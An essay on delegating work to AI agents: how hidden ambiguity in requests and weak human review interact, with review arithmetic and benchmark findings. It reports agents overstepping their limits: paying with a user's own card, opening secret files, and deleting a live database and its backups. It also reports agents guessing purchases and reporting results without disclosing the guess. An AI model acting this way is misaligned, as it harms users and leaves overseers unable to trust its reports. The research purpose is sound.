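# Human Judgement as the Arbiter of AI Work, and How Well a Task Must Be Understood Before It Is Delegated

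## What it means to delegate a task and judge the result

Delegating a task to an AI system means describing a result and leaving the system to work out how to produce it. With most software, a person chooses each operation, such as deleting a word or sorting a column, and the program performs it. Language models, which learn to produce text by training on large amounts of it, made it practical to describe the result in ordinary words. Developers have since built agents by placing these models inside a harness, the software that gives the model context and tools and runs its actions. An agent can search files, execute code and send messages over many steps without a person choosing each one.

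In programming, at least, people now routinely delegate in this way. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, analysed about 400,000 sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. It reports that average use of the tool is 20 hours a week, and that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that show coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

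The delegator is whoever hands over the task and bears the consequences of the result. They need the request to convey what they mean, and they need somebody to be able to tell afterwards whether the result is right, but either of these can fail without anyone noticing.

### Specifying, carrying out, accepting

*Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) divides an exchange between a person and an AI system into three steps: the person specifies an outcome, the system does the work, and the person assesses the result and decides what to do next. Its example is the request "Write me a TODO app", which leaves open the programming language, the platform and the features. A good coding assistant would describe the app before writing it and name the libraries and coding style it would use. Afterwards, it would give the user a safe place to run the code and check whether it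 does what they wanted.

An agent complicates this cycle because it acts on the delegator's behalf. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes delegation as more than splitting a job into parts, because the delegator also transfers authority and somebody has to answer for the outcome. For example, a sales director might tell an agent with access to the company's files and email to "prepare last quarter's sales report and send it to the regional leads".

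The specification is everything the director has told the agent, which here comes to one sentence plus whatever context the harness supplies. The intended task is what the director wants done, including the parts that went without saying, and quite a lot went without saying:

- "Sales" could mean gross sales, or net sales after returns and discounts. A region with many returns may lead on one measure and trail on the other.
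- The company may hold figures both in its billing system and in the database where salespeople log their deals, and the two can disagree about the last days of a quarter.
- The director did not say which records the agent may open. Individual commission payments might sit in the same folder as the totals.
- It is unclear who counts as a lead. There may be an acting manager, or an outside distributor who runs a small region.

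A colleague who had put together the previous report would settle most of this from memory, but an agent without that history has to fill the gaps some other way. According to *The Specification Spectrum*, an article on programming with AI, engineers used to guess how borrowed code behaved, and now "the machine is guessing what the human wants".

Some gaps appear only after the work has begun. *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to book a flight to a conference. The company payment account has expired, so the agent pays with the user's own saved card and reports only that the flight is booked. The flight is suitable, but the user has unknowingly paid for it. The user had given the agent permission to book the flight, but not to choose who pays. The sales agent could make a similar mistake. If it can't access the billing system, it might build the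 report from an old export in a shared folder, and the report would look complete.

The last step is arbitration, in which the delegator accepts, rejects or replaces an output, or picks one of several. What the delegator can see limits how well they can decide. Long and Chilton contrast the message "Your flight is confirmed" with one that includes the price and the fact that the flight lands half an hour after the user's deadline. Only the longer message lets the user compare the result with the request.

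The director's verdict can also decide whether anyone uses the report only if it comes after the report is prepared and before it is sent. Tomašev and colleagues list reversibility among the properties of a task, and give the example that drafting an email is reversible but sending one outside the organisation is not. The same distinction applies to the sales report, but the director asks for it to be prepared and sent in one go. The leads therefore have the report by the time the director reads it, and rejecting it then can only lead to an awkward correction.

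### Verification and judgement

Frederickson's *Distinguishing Verification from Judgment in Human-in-the-Loop Evidence Synthesis* separates two kinds of review, verification and judgement. The paper concerns evidence synthesis, the work of combining findings from many medical studies, with AI doing some of the sorting and extracting. A reviewer who confirms that the AI copied a figure correctly is doing verification, which means checking an output against a standard fixed in advance. Deciding whether a borderline study belongs in the collection takes judgement, because there is no such standard. The answer depends on whether missing a relevant study would do more harm than including an irrelevant one, and that depends on what the collection is for. Frederickson concludes that adding a human reviewer does not resolve such cases unless somebody makes the decision rule explicit.

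The argument is conceptual and has no experimental support, but the distinction is easy to recognise outside medicine. A shopper verifies a grocery delivery by comparing it with the shopping list, but uses judgement to decide whether the shop's substitute for the missing fennel will do for tonight's dinner. The director verifies that the total in the sales report matches the ledger, and judges whether the summary gives each lead a fair picture of the quarter.

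*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) borrows a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks from the AI researcher Jan Leike. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree. Adding up a restaurant bill is a crisp task, while writing a good essay is a fuzzy one because, as Huyen points out in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, there is no settled definition of "good" to test it against.

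A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down the rule they apply, and Bowkis and colleagues count this as a fuzzy task that is easy to supervise. They reserve "hard to supervise" for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. The effort of judging also varies. Huyen observes that a reviewer can spot a bad book summary at once if it is gibberish, but may have to read the book to judge a coherent one. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares dividing tasks into "easy-to-verify" and "hard-to-verify" to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens.

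Many tasks mix parts that a test can check with parts that a person must judge. In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues show a pattern that GPT-5 produced for checking dates in the order day, month, year. The pattern expects the month first, so anyone who tries 31-12-2025 will see it wrongly rejected. But a request for a pattern that recognises the countries of "North America" leaves open whether the Caribbean belongs. No test can settle that, because the question has no canonical answer, and Prasad and colleagues argue that a person would have to decide even if the model were perfect.

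"Regional leads" is a phrase of the same kind, and so, less obviously, is "sales". Someone has to choose between gross and net before the sales total has a precise meaning, even though it looks like the most precise figure in the report. Until then there are two correct totals, and a reviewer with the right ledger could confirm either.

### Why a verdict counts twice

A human verdict determines whether a particular output is used. It can also shape future outputs through reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the main methods for making language models follow instructions. People compare outputs and mark the ones they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which scores new outputs by how well people would probably like them. They then adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. Terry and colleagues note that this is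 why alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, care whether raters can evaluate outputs effectively. If the sales director wrongly accepts a report, a few regional leads get bad figures, but if the people who supply training comparisons keep making the same mistake, the model learns to write reports of that sort. Bowkis and colleagues make the general point that training on human feedback optimises work to appear correct to human judges, which is the same as being correct only where the judges can tell the difference.

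### The arithmetic of a verdict

How much a review is worth depends on three numbers. Let *p* be the share of outputs that is right before anyone looks at them. Let *a* be the share of right outputs that the reviewer accepts, and *b* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts, known as the false acceptance rate. Of all outputs, a share *pa* is right and gets accepted, and a share (1 − *p*)*b* is wrong and gets accepted. So the share of accepted outputs that is right is

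*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose the agent prepares 100 sales reports and 80 of them are right. The director accepts 95% of the right ones, which makes 76. If the director also accepts 30% of the wrong ones, six bad reports get through, and 76 of the 82 accepted reports are right, or about 93%. If the director accepts 70% of the wrong ones, 14 get through and the figure falls to about 84%. If the director accepts wrong reports as often as right ones, so that *b* equals *a*, the figure is 80%, the same as without any review. In that case, the director has spent time reviewing 100 reports and rejected only five, four of which were right.

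The table gives the same calculation for other starting points, with *a* held at 0.95.

| False acceptance rate *b* | Accepted outputs that are right, if *p* = 0.5 | if *p* = 0.8 | if *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 76% | 93% | 98% |
| 0.7 | 58% | 84% | 96% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 80% | 95% |

In odds form, the rule is that a review multiplies the odds that an output is right by *a*/*b*. This factor is a little over 3 when *b* is 0.3 and about 1.4 when *b* is 0.7. A strict reviewer who also rejects plenty of good work can therefore raise the odds no more than a lenient one does, because the increase depends only on the ratio.

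The formula also shows how much better the agent must be to make up for weak review. A director who accepts 70% of wrong reports can still reach 93%, but only if about 90% of the reports are right to begin with, up from 80%, so the agent would have to make half as many mistakes. A more capable agent could achieve this, and so could a better specification, since some reports are wrong only because the agent took "sales" to mean gross when the director meant net.

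In practice, a delegator seldom knows any of these numbers. Published test scores may be too optimistic a source for *p*. Another LessWrong post, *benchmarking real work*, warns that benchmarks such as HCAST, a set of software tasks, contain too few fuzzy tasks and so may overstate what systems can do on long work. The rate at which people accept outputs doesn't reveal *b* either. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see before the agent acts. That rate would be consistent with flawless review if 97% of the actions were sound, but if only 80% were, reviewers would be letting through at least 85% of the unsound ones. Anthropic says most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but it also suspects that users approve some out of habit. It cites the figure in support of a product setting that relies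 less on manual approval.

The formula treats *p* and *b* as separate, but they may be related. A director who never thought about returns will write a request that does not mention them, and the same oversight will keep the director from seeing anything wrong with a report of gross sales. Judging whether delegation is reliable therefore means answering two questions together: can a person tell right outputs from wrong ones often enough for the verdict to be useful, and how much must the delegator settle before handing over the task?

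## How ambiguity hides in a request

A director asks for last quarter's sales report. The request looks complete to the director, and would probably look complete to most people in the company, but it leaves open whether to deduct returns. The director misses this because they have only ever pictured one kind of report.

### What counts as hidden ambiguity

A specification is ambiguous if it has more than one reasonable reading and those readings lead to different results. Many phrases meet only the first condition. "Last quarter" might mean the calendar quarter or the company's financial quarter, but if the financial year starts in January, these are the same three months. "Sales" is ambiguous because it could mean gross or net sales, and the totals differ.

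A missing requirement is something the intended task demands but the specification leaves out. The director wants the agent to stay out of the individual commission payments, but nothing in the request addresses this. Such an omission is harder to find than an ambiguity. Someone who rereads the request slowly may notice the word "sales" and wonder which kind is meant, but no word in it would prompt them to think about commission payments.

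Either kind of gap is hidden if the delegator has not noticed it when handing over the task. For example, a director who has thought only of net sales does not realise that asking for "sales" leaves the agent to choose between two meanings. The gap would not be hidden if the director knew both meanings and deliberately left the choice to the agent.

Vagueness is mostly harmless by comparison. If the director asks for a "short" summary, nobody can name the word count at which a summary stops being short, but either 150 or 200 words would do. Vagueness becomes a problem only when the readings differ enough to matter, as when the agent writes two pages and the director wanted a paragraph.

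The agent can also make a plain error. It does so if the director asks for sales "net of returns" and it reports gross sales. It makes the same error if the director asks only for "sales" but the harness also gave the agent a company policy that excludes returns, because the policy is part of the specification. The director sees the same wrong total in every case. A more careful agent would avoid the error, but an agent can't determine through care alone which of two reasonable readings the director had in mind.

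### Why delegators miss it

Economists and legal scholars have studied a similar problem for decades, because nobody can write a contract that covers everything. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) applied this work to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. A complete contract would state what the agent should do, and what it gets in return, in every possible situation. Their example of a contract that only looks complete is a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties presumably don't mean to require delivery after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or payment for rotten peas, but the contract doesn't mention either case.

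Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list several reasons why contracts have gaps. The drafters may fail to think of a circumstance, or decide that covering it isn't worth the effort. They may leave out a term because no court could check it at reasonable cost. They may also leave a gap deliberately, expecting to renegotiate once they know more or to have a court fill it. In most of these cases the drafters know the gap exists. Hidden ambiguity comes mainly from failing to think of a circumstance, and rereading one's own request does little to fix that.

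Contracts between people work anyway because law and custom supply terms that the contracts leave out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss an example from earlier AI safety research, in which a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. When somebody later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward doesn't account for vases. A person hired on the same terms would walk around the vase. She knows without asking that she might have to pay for it or lose the job, and she would feel bad about breaking it.

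Implied terms also help explain why delegators overlook gaps in their requests. A director who has spent years giving colleagues short instructions has seldom seen what those instructions left out, because the colleagues filled it in. The gap may have been in every request, but it becomes a problem only when the work goes to a person or an AI without the same background.

The 2018 argument concerned reward functions, the formulas that score an AI system's behaviour in training. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends it to language models, arguing that nobody can specify the desired behaviour for every possible input and output. Language models have an advantage over the box-carrying robot because they have learned from a great deal of text about how people treat other people's belongings. They probably supply many of the general implied terms already. Local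 terms are harder to supply, because text from the internet doesn't reveal that this company reports net sales, or that the commission payments sit in the same folder as the totals. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also doubted that developers could build in the right norms permanently, since the right behaviour depends on the situation. The vase matters much less if the boxes contain medical equipment that patients urgently need, but that changes again if the patients hold the vase sacred.

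*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of what people leave out of requests to deep-research agents, which search the web over many steps and write long reports with citations. Three junior researchers used such an agent for two weeks on questions from their own work, and rewrote any question whose answer fell short. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information that the first one lacked. Of these 176 first questions, 45% omitted a limit such as a period or a population, 37% lacked a precise technical term and 33% left out a preference about the answer. The results show that people can find their own omissions after reading an answer. They can't show how common such omissions are, because the sample was small and the figures cover only questions that went badly the first time.

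### Finished work that breaks an unstated rule

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do when information is ambiguous or missing. Its 48 practical tasks, including setting folder permissions, transcribing audio and scheduling meetings, are adapted from two existing benchmarks, and each has seven versions. One version gives full information. In each of the other six, one kind of information is either ambiguous or missing: the goal (what to produce), the context (which inputs and tools to use) or the constraints (what the agent may open or change).

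One task is to produce a sales report. In every version, the agent has to read a sales policy and the transactions, calculate totals and submit a report. The full request also identifies the authoritative source and includes sample output showing that the policy excludes returns. The version with ambiguous context includes an instruction to work out the right context from the available sources. The version with missing context leaves out even that instruction and the instructions for submitting the result.

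Huang and colleagues ran five models in four harnesses, three times on each version of each task, for a total of 20,160 runs. The models were GLM-5.3, two from DeepSeek and two from OpenAI. A program checked whether the agent had completed the task, meaning that the required files existed and the agent had taken the required steps. It separately checked the log of the agent's actions for compliance with the constraints. A run succeeded only if it passed both checks. The program applied the same checks to all seven versions, so it judged some agents on constraints they had never received.

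| Information in the request | Completed | Complied | Succeeded | Agent asked | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
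| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Almost a quarter of runs failed even with full information, because of plain errors or running out of time, and a better request would not have prevented these failures. When the goal was missing, most agents followed the rules but did not finish, which a delegator would notice at once. Gaps in context made agents search more. With ambiguous context, they used 69% more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) than with full information, but still completed far fewer tasks.

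When constraints were missing, agents completed 77.5% of runs, slightly more than with full information, but every completed run broke a rule. The 4.7% of runs that complied all failed to finish.

Such work looks finished because the output often doesn't show whether the agent followed the constraints. In one task, the agent writes a report from a website's access logs. Huang and colleagues compared twelve runs of this task by one of the DeepSeek models, half with full information and half with ambiguous constraints. All twelve reports were identical to the last byte, but five of the runs had failed the compliance check. In one of those five, the agent had opened internal metadata and secret material that it did not need.

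Nobody who reads only the reports can tell those five runs from the other seven, however expert or attentive they are. This is the case in which *b* equals *a* and the review changes nothing. The sales director would have the same problem if the agent had read everyone's commission payments while calculating a correct total. To catch this, the director would have to check the log of what the agent opened and know to look for commission payments.

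The 0.0% figure is too harsh, however. In Huang and colleagues' example of a meeting-scheduling task, the full request forbids opening protected profiles, and the tool descriptions warn that the material is private and unnecessary. The version with missing constraints removes both warnings and adds an instruction to use any readiness or validation material that seems useful, so an agent that opens the profile is arguably doing as it was told. The result shows, unsurprisingly, that agents don't guess a prohibition when the request points the other way, but it is weak evidence of how they treat private files that nobody has mentioned. The ambiguous version, in which agents complied in 46.6% of runs, is somewhat fairer because it keeps a ban on clearly secret material, though its tool descriptions also present the restricted files as part of the job.

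The last column of the table estimates what would happen if somebody answered the agents' questions. Nobody did in the experiment, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask was scored as unfinished. Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the same task with full information. This raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing. When the constraints were missing, success reached only 3.2%, because only 4.9% of runs contained a question and about 65% of those would have succeeded with full information.

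These estimates are probably optimistic, because they assume that the answer would restore everything the request left out, and they ignore any rule the agent broke before asking. The 300-second limit on each run was short for some tasks but seems to have mattered little. Excluding the runs that hit the limit raises success with full information from 76.5% to 79.2% and leaves success with missing constraints at zero.

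The models' ranking also changed. The two OpenAI models had the highest success rates with full information and the lowest across the six incomplete versions. Many benchmarks test models on requests carefully written to be complete, so a delegator who takes *p* from such a score may overestimate it for an ordinary request, and may even pick the wrong model.

### How agents fill the gap

AM-Bench changed the tool descriptions along with the request, so it is hard to tell how much the request's wording mattered on its own. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only the request in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, covers DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running, which includes routine jobs such as deleting old branches of code and rolling back a faulty release. It has 69 kinds of task, each based on a documented incident, security flaw or known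 behaviour of a tool.

Ji and colleagues wrote every task in 32 ways. They varied how clearly the request stated the intended action and how precisely it identified the object of that action, each on four levels. The wording for the object ranged from a full and unique name to a phrase like "the old one" that fits several candidates. They also varied whether the action took place on a contained system or a shared one where a mistake would spread. This gave 2,208 prompts. The files, the tools and the correct action stayed the same throughout, and a program compared the system before and after each run to identify what the agent had changed.

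The paper tested five combinations of model and harness. Among the runs in which the agent acted, between 55.8% and 67.8% touched the wrong object or did more than the task required. The abstract mistakenly gives these figures as shares of all runs. The range for all runs, including those in which the agent held back, is 27.0% to 46.3%.

Imprecise wording about the object did the most harm. When the request named the object fully, the agent did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs where it acted. With the least precise wording, this fell to 8.6%, and the agent acted on the wrong object in 75.1% of runs. Unclear wording about the action did less harm because agents could often work out the action if they knew the object. In that case, the share fell from 50.9% to 29.4%.

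Agents acted almost as often on shared systems (64.0% of runs) as on contained ones (65.5%), though a person would be expected to slow down when the stakes are higher. Ji and colleagues cite a reported case from 2026 in which an agent was working on the staging environment, a test copy of the system, at a company called PocketOS. The agent deleted the live database and its backups, disrupting the car-rental businesses that depended on them.

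The benchmark has limits. The agents ran without human confirmation, in simplified copies of real systems, and the program recognised only one correct action per task. Two of the three models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, are small, and larger ones may be more careful. A real engineer would also know something about the organisation.

The pattern of questions in this study may explain why so few agents asked about constraints in AM-Bench. Agents asked more often as the object became less certain, but not as the stakes rose, and not consistently as the intended action became less clear. Ji and colleagues suggest that an uncertain object is easy to ask about. The agent can see four old branches and ask which one to delete. When a constraint is missing, the agent has no such list of candidates. It has a working tool and sees no sign that anything is missing.

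How often an agent asks questions also depends on the model and the harness. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of its runs and Haiku in about 40%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in its own company's harness but only 10.5% in another, possibly because the first gives the model a ready-made way to ask the user a question. A delegator therefore can't conclude from a lack of questions that the request was clear.

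If an agent guesses wrong about a branch and deletes it, someone can at least see that the branch is gone. A wrong guess can be much harder to see in the work of the deep-research agents that Wen and colleagues tested, which produce only text. The researchers rewrote questions from three benchmarks to remove limits, blur technical terms, drop preferences, or do all three at once. They gave the rewritten questions to three agents and had another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, score each answer against the requirements of the original question.

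When all three kinds of detail were removed, scores fell by between 26% and 65%, depending on the agent and the benchmark. Citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the claims attached to them, did not change significantly, staying at about 50% for one agent and 70% for another. Someone who checked the report's citations would therefore find it about as well supported as before. One question concerned a drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the tonsillectomy was left out, the answer shifted towards patients who cough up blood from the lungs, and its score halved.

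Not every omission did harm. Another question asked how a drug works in moderate-to-severe eczema, and removing "moderate-to-severe" left the score at the maximum. The shorter question could be read in more ways, but they all led to the same answer, so the added ambiguity did not matter.

Wen and colleagues sorted the agents' responses by whether they asked the user a question, stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no sign of noticing a gap. Even for the questions with the most detail removed, the agents showed no sign of noticing in 48% to 93% of cases, depending on the agent and benchmark. They asked a question in at most 18%, and two of the three agents hardly ever did. In three of the four conditions, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers that showed no sign of noticing a gap, perhaps because agents only mention a gap when it is large.

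One objection to this design, and to AM-Bench, is that a person who types the broad question may want the broad answer, yet the score penalises the agent for missing a need that nobody expressed. At least one of the agents also can't hold a conversation, so asking a question would have ended the exchange. But the junior researchers were in much the same position as the benchmark's imagined user. They had not fully stated what they needed, and they received a report that looked complete but did not meet that need.

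Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, tested an extreme case of a missing requirement by removing the whole task description. They stopped agents partway through jobs in a simulated household, science laboratory and online shop, and replaced the description with "xxxx". The agents could still see what had happened so far, what was in front of them and the available actions. The instructions explicitly allowed them to ask the user a question instead of acting.

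Five models each gave ten responses at each of 400 such points. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the OpenAI models in AM-Bench, acted in 81.3% of its responses in the household, 36.7% in the laboratory and 94.6% in the shop. The other four models acted at least 72.8% of the time in the household and at least 92.1% in the shop. The models were more likely to act when the next step seemed obvious. In the household, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7% of responses at points where, for instance, it had just picked something up and arrived at a cupboard, but in 28.9% where it still had to choose an object or a destination.

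Part of this is reasonable, because the earlier steps came from agents that did have a task and so contain clues about what it was. A person who walks into a half-finished job might also carry on with it. More worryingly, some models recognised the problem and went ahead anyway. In the shop, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash acknowledged in 920 of its 960 actions that it did not know the requirements. Qwen3.5-Plus noted that nobody had stated the user's goal, then saw that it had just selected grey curtains, inferred that the user must have wanted grey, and bought them. A delegator who sees only the order confirmation would not know that the colour was a guess.

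Liu and colleagues suggest that training may encourage this. Developers often train agents to imitate recordings of successful work. If a recording shows an agent selecting grey and then buying, a model can predict the purchase either by checking the product against the request or by just continuing the sequence. Both methods fit the recording equally well, so training doesn't particularly reward checking. When the researchers trained seven models on such recordings, the models began to give less attention to the task description and more to the current situation. In most settings, training also made the models more likely to repeat the recorded action after the researchers swapped in a task it didn't fit.

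The problem persisted when the researchers trained a model on recordings in which every response began by restating the task. In one example, this model correctly wrote that it had to put two phones in the safe and then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. The request was complete, so the person who wrote it could have done nothing more to prevent the model's error.

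## How much must be settled before the task is handed over

The director could state in the request that "sales" means net sales, name the database, list the folders to leave alone, define "regional lead" and set a length for the summary. But that request might take longer to write than the report. Only some of these points are worth settling beforehand, and a short calculation can help identify which.

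### What a question is worth

Settling an ambiguity takes time, whether the director thinks the point through alone or the agent asks and waits for an answer. The information gained removes the risk that the agent guesses wrong.

Let *q* be the chance that the agent picks the intended reading without help, and let *d* be the chance that a review catches the mistake if it picks a wrong one. *R* is the cost of redoing the work after a mistake comes to light, and *L* is the loss if nobody notices. The agent guesses wrong with probability 1 − *q*. The director then either catches the mistake and pays *R*, or misses it and pays *L*. The expected cost of leaving the point open is

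(1 − *q*)(*dR* + (1 − *d*)*L*).

If this is more than the cost of asking, the director should settle the point first. The term 1 − *d* is the false acceptance rate from the earlier arithmetic, applied only to outputs that are wrong because the agent misread the request.

Suppose the agent has a 90% chance of guessing correctly that "sales" means net sales. Redoing the report takes one hour, while a wrong report that reaches the regional leads wastes 40 hours on corrections and abandoned plans. If the director would catch half of such mistakes, asking first saves an average of 0.1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 40), or about two hours. If the director would catch all of them, it saves 0.1 × 1 hour, or six minutes.

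The table adds two other levels of review. Its last column shows how sure the director must be of the agent's guess to justify skipping a five-minute question.

| Chance *d* that review catches a wrong reading | Value of settling the point | Confidence needed to skip a five-minute question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 hours | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 2 hours 3 minutes | 99.6% |
| 0.9 | 29 minutes | 98.3% |
| 1 | 6 minutes | 91.7% |

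Good review therefore lets a delegator tolerate ambiguity. A director who always spots a gross total can let the agent guess and correct any mistake, but one who misses half of them should have the agent ask unless its guess is almost certain to be right. In this example, the director told the agent to send the report as soon as it was ready, so their review can't prevent the loss and the top row applies.

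This link between reviewing and specifying holds only if *L* is larger than *R*. If nobody will act on the report before the next draft, an unnoticed mistake might waste only an hour. The question is then worth six minutes, however good the review is.

The formula assumes that the answer removes all the risk and that the reviewer never rejects a correct report. It also treats a small chance of a large loss as equivalent to a small loss that is certain, which a cautious director might not accept.

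Statisticians and decision theorists have long studied such choices as problems of the value of information. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied it to language-model agents, which weighed the expected benefit of asking a question against the user's effort in answering it. They tested the method on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives, with the largest advantage when questions demanded a lot of effort. One alternative is a fixed confidence threshold, such as asking whenever the agent is less than 90% sure. With that rule, an equally confident agent would make the same decision for a rough draft as for a report going to every region, although the losses from a mistake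 are very different.

The value of a question also depends on when the agent asks it. An answer that comes before the agent has calculated anything saves the whole hour of rework, and a later one saves none. But the agent may not know there is anything to ask until it opens the database and finds separate columns for gross and net sales. The best time to ask is then, before it builds anything on a guess.

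### When nobody can estimate the risk

The calculation works only for ambiguities the director has noticed. A director who has never thought about returns cannot estimate *q* and in effect assumes it is 1, which makes the question worth nothing.

The real value of settling the point could be very high. Suppose the agent is as likely to report gross sales as net, and the director would accept either figure as the sales total. With *q* at 0.5 and *d* at 0, settling the point is worth 20 hours.

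Experience with the agent doesn't necessarily correct this. The director only learns about the mistakes that somebody catches, a share (1 − *q*)*d* of all reports, so worse review makes the agent appear more reliable. If the agent misreads 10 requests in 100 and the director catches half, they see five mistakes and conclude that the agent guesses right 95% of the time. They will then value the question at about one hour when it is worth two.

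Somebody else therefore has to point out the ambiguity. A colleague might do it, or the agent might ask whether to deduct returns. The director learns from such a question that there is a choice, which may be more useful than anything the director could have added to the request unaided. How far this helps depends on whether agents ask about the right things and whether the delegator can answer.

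### What clarifying questions achieve

To study questions in long tasks, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, started with complete requests from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of many software tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work in a software firm; and SWE-Bench Pro, which involves repairing real code. A language model divided each request into pieces of information and scored each piece on how badly the task would go without it and how easily an agent could guess it. The researchers could then remove pieces that were both important and hard to guess. This method is close to the formula above, with ease of guessing as *q* and importance as the loss.

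After deleting one or two pieces from a request, the researchers ran agents on the shortened version several times to see whether the missing pieces mattered. Every run failed in 121 of the final 285 variants, results varied in 94, and the agents reliably worked out what was missing in the other 70. The researchers discarded shortened requests that made sense as different tasks, such as a request to find all users instead of those aged 18 to 34. This partly answers the objection that someone who types a broad request may want a broad answer.

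The agents could ask questions of a simulated user, a language model that had the full request. It answered questions about the deleted pieces and told the agent to use its own judgement about everything else. The table shows the results on MCP-Atlas, where an agent succeeded if at least one of its three attempts did. The last column is the gain in percentage points divided by the number of questions the agent asked across all its runs.

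| Model | Full request | Shortened request | Shortened, with questions | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 0.15 |

The 100% scores come from choosing tasks that those three models could already do. Asking questions recovered between 43% and 67% of the points lost to the deletions. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked more than twice as many questions.

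Results on the other benchmarks were less consistent. GPT-5.2 rose from 69% to 91% on SWE-Bench Pro, while Sonnet asked questions in only 11% of its runs there and gained nothing. On TheAgentCompany, no model gained much more than seven points. These small gains may be noise, because Gemini 3 Flash's score for partial progress on SWE-Bench Pro was also seven points higher in the runs where it could ask questions, even though it asked none.

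Gain per question is also a poor guide when mistakes are serious. An agent can score well on it by asking only the most obvious questions and guessing the rest. If an unnoticed mistake would waste 40 hours, the director should be willing to answer several questions of little value to get one that prevents it.

The kind of gap mattered too. When the deleted piece was a constraint, Opus succeeded on 37% of the MCP-Atlas tasks without questions and 78% with them. Agents in AM-Bench seldom asked about missing constraints, but the two studies use the word differently. Pu and colleagues mostly mean things like a threshold or a date range, which an agent needs to produce an answer, whereas many of the constraints in AM-Bench were prohibitions.

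They also found that vague wording could do more harm than leaving a detail out. An agent told to use "the file" may confidently choose one, but it is more likely to notice the gap if the instructions don't mention a file at all.

In a separate test, the researchers told Sonnet how disruptive it would be to interrupt the user. In one version, the user was sitting beside the agent, waiting to answer questions. In another, the user was a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. The table gives totals for 300 runs on MCP-Atlas.

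| What the agent learned about the user | Questions asked | Gain in partial-progress score |
|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Working on other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Waiting to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 points |

Saying nothing led to 62 more questions and 6.6 more points than the executive version. The next 80 questions added only 2.3 points. Sonnet also asked more when the missing information mattered more. It averaged about one question per run when the information was critical and the user was waiting, and about one question every five runs when the information was harmless and the user was busy.

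A sentence or two from the delegator can therefore change how often an agent asks questions, though this experiment covers only one model. Somebody who says "I'm very busy, use your judgement" will get more guesses, which is reasonable only if they can spot the bad ones. People probably say it most often when they also have little time to review the result.

The quality of the questions matters as well as the number. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed details from 250 bug reports and had a separate model question a simulated user before a coding agent began work. The agent fixed 22.4% of the bugs without any questions and 41.6% with the full reports. It fixed 35.6% when GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 questions per report, and 36.8% when CLARITI, a much smaller model they trained to ask questions, asked an average of 3.0. The difference between 35.6% and 36.8% is three bugs,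 so CLARITI matched GPT-5 with fewer questions.

The training rewarded questions that were relevant to the bug, answerable by a user, and not already answered in the bug report. It also rewarded asking for the kinds of information most closely associated with success. Error messages and other direct evidence of what went wrong had the strongest association, although the estimates were imprecise. CLARITI asked for this evidence in 26% of its questions, compared with 10% for GPT-5.

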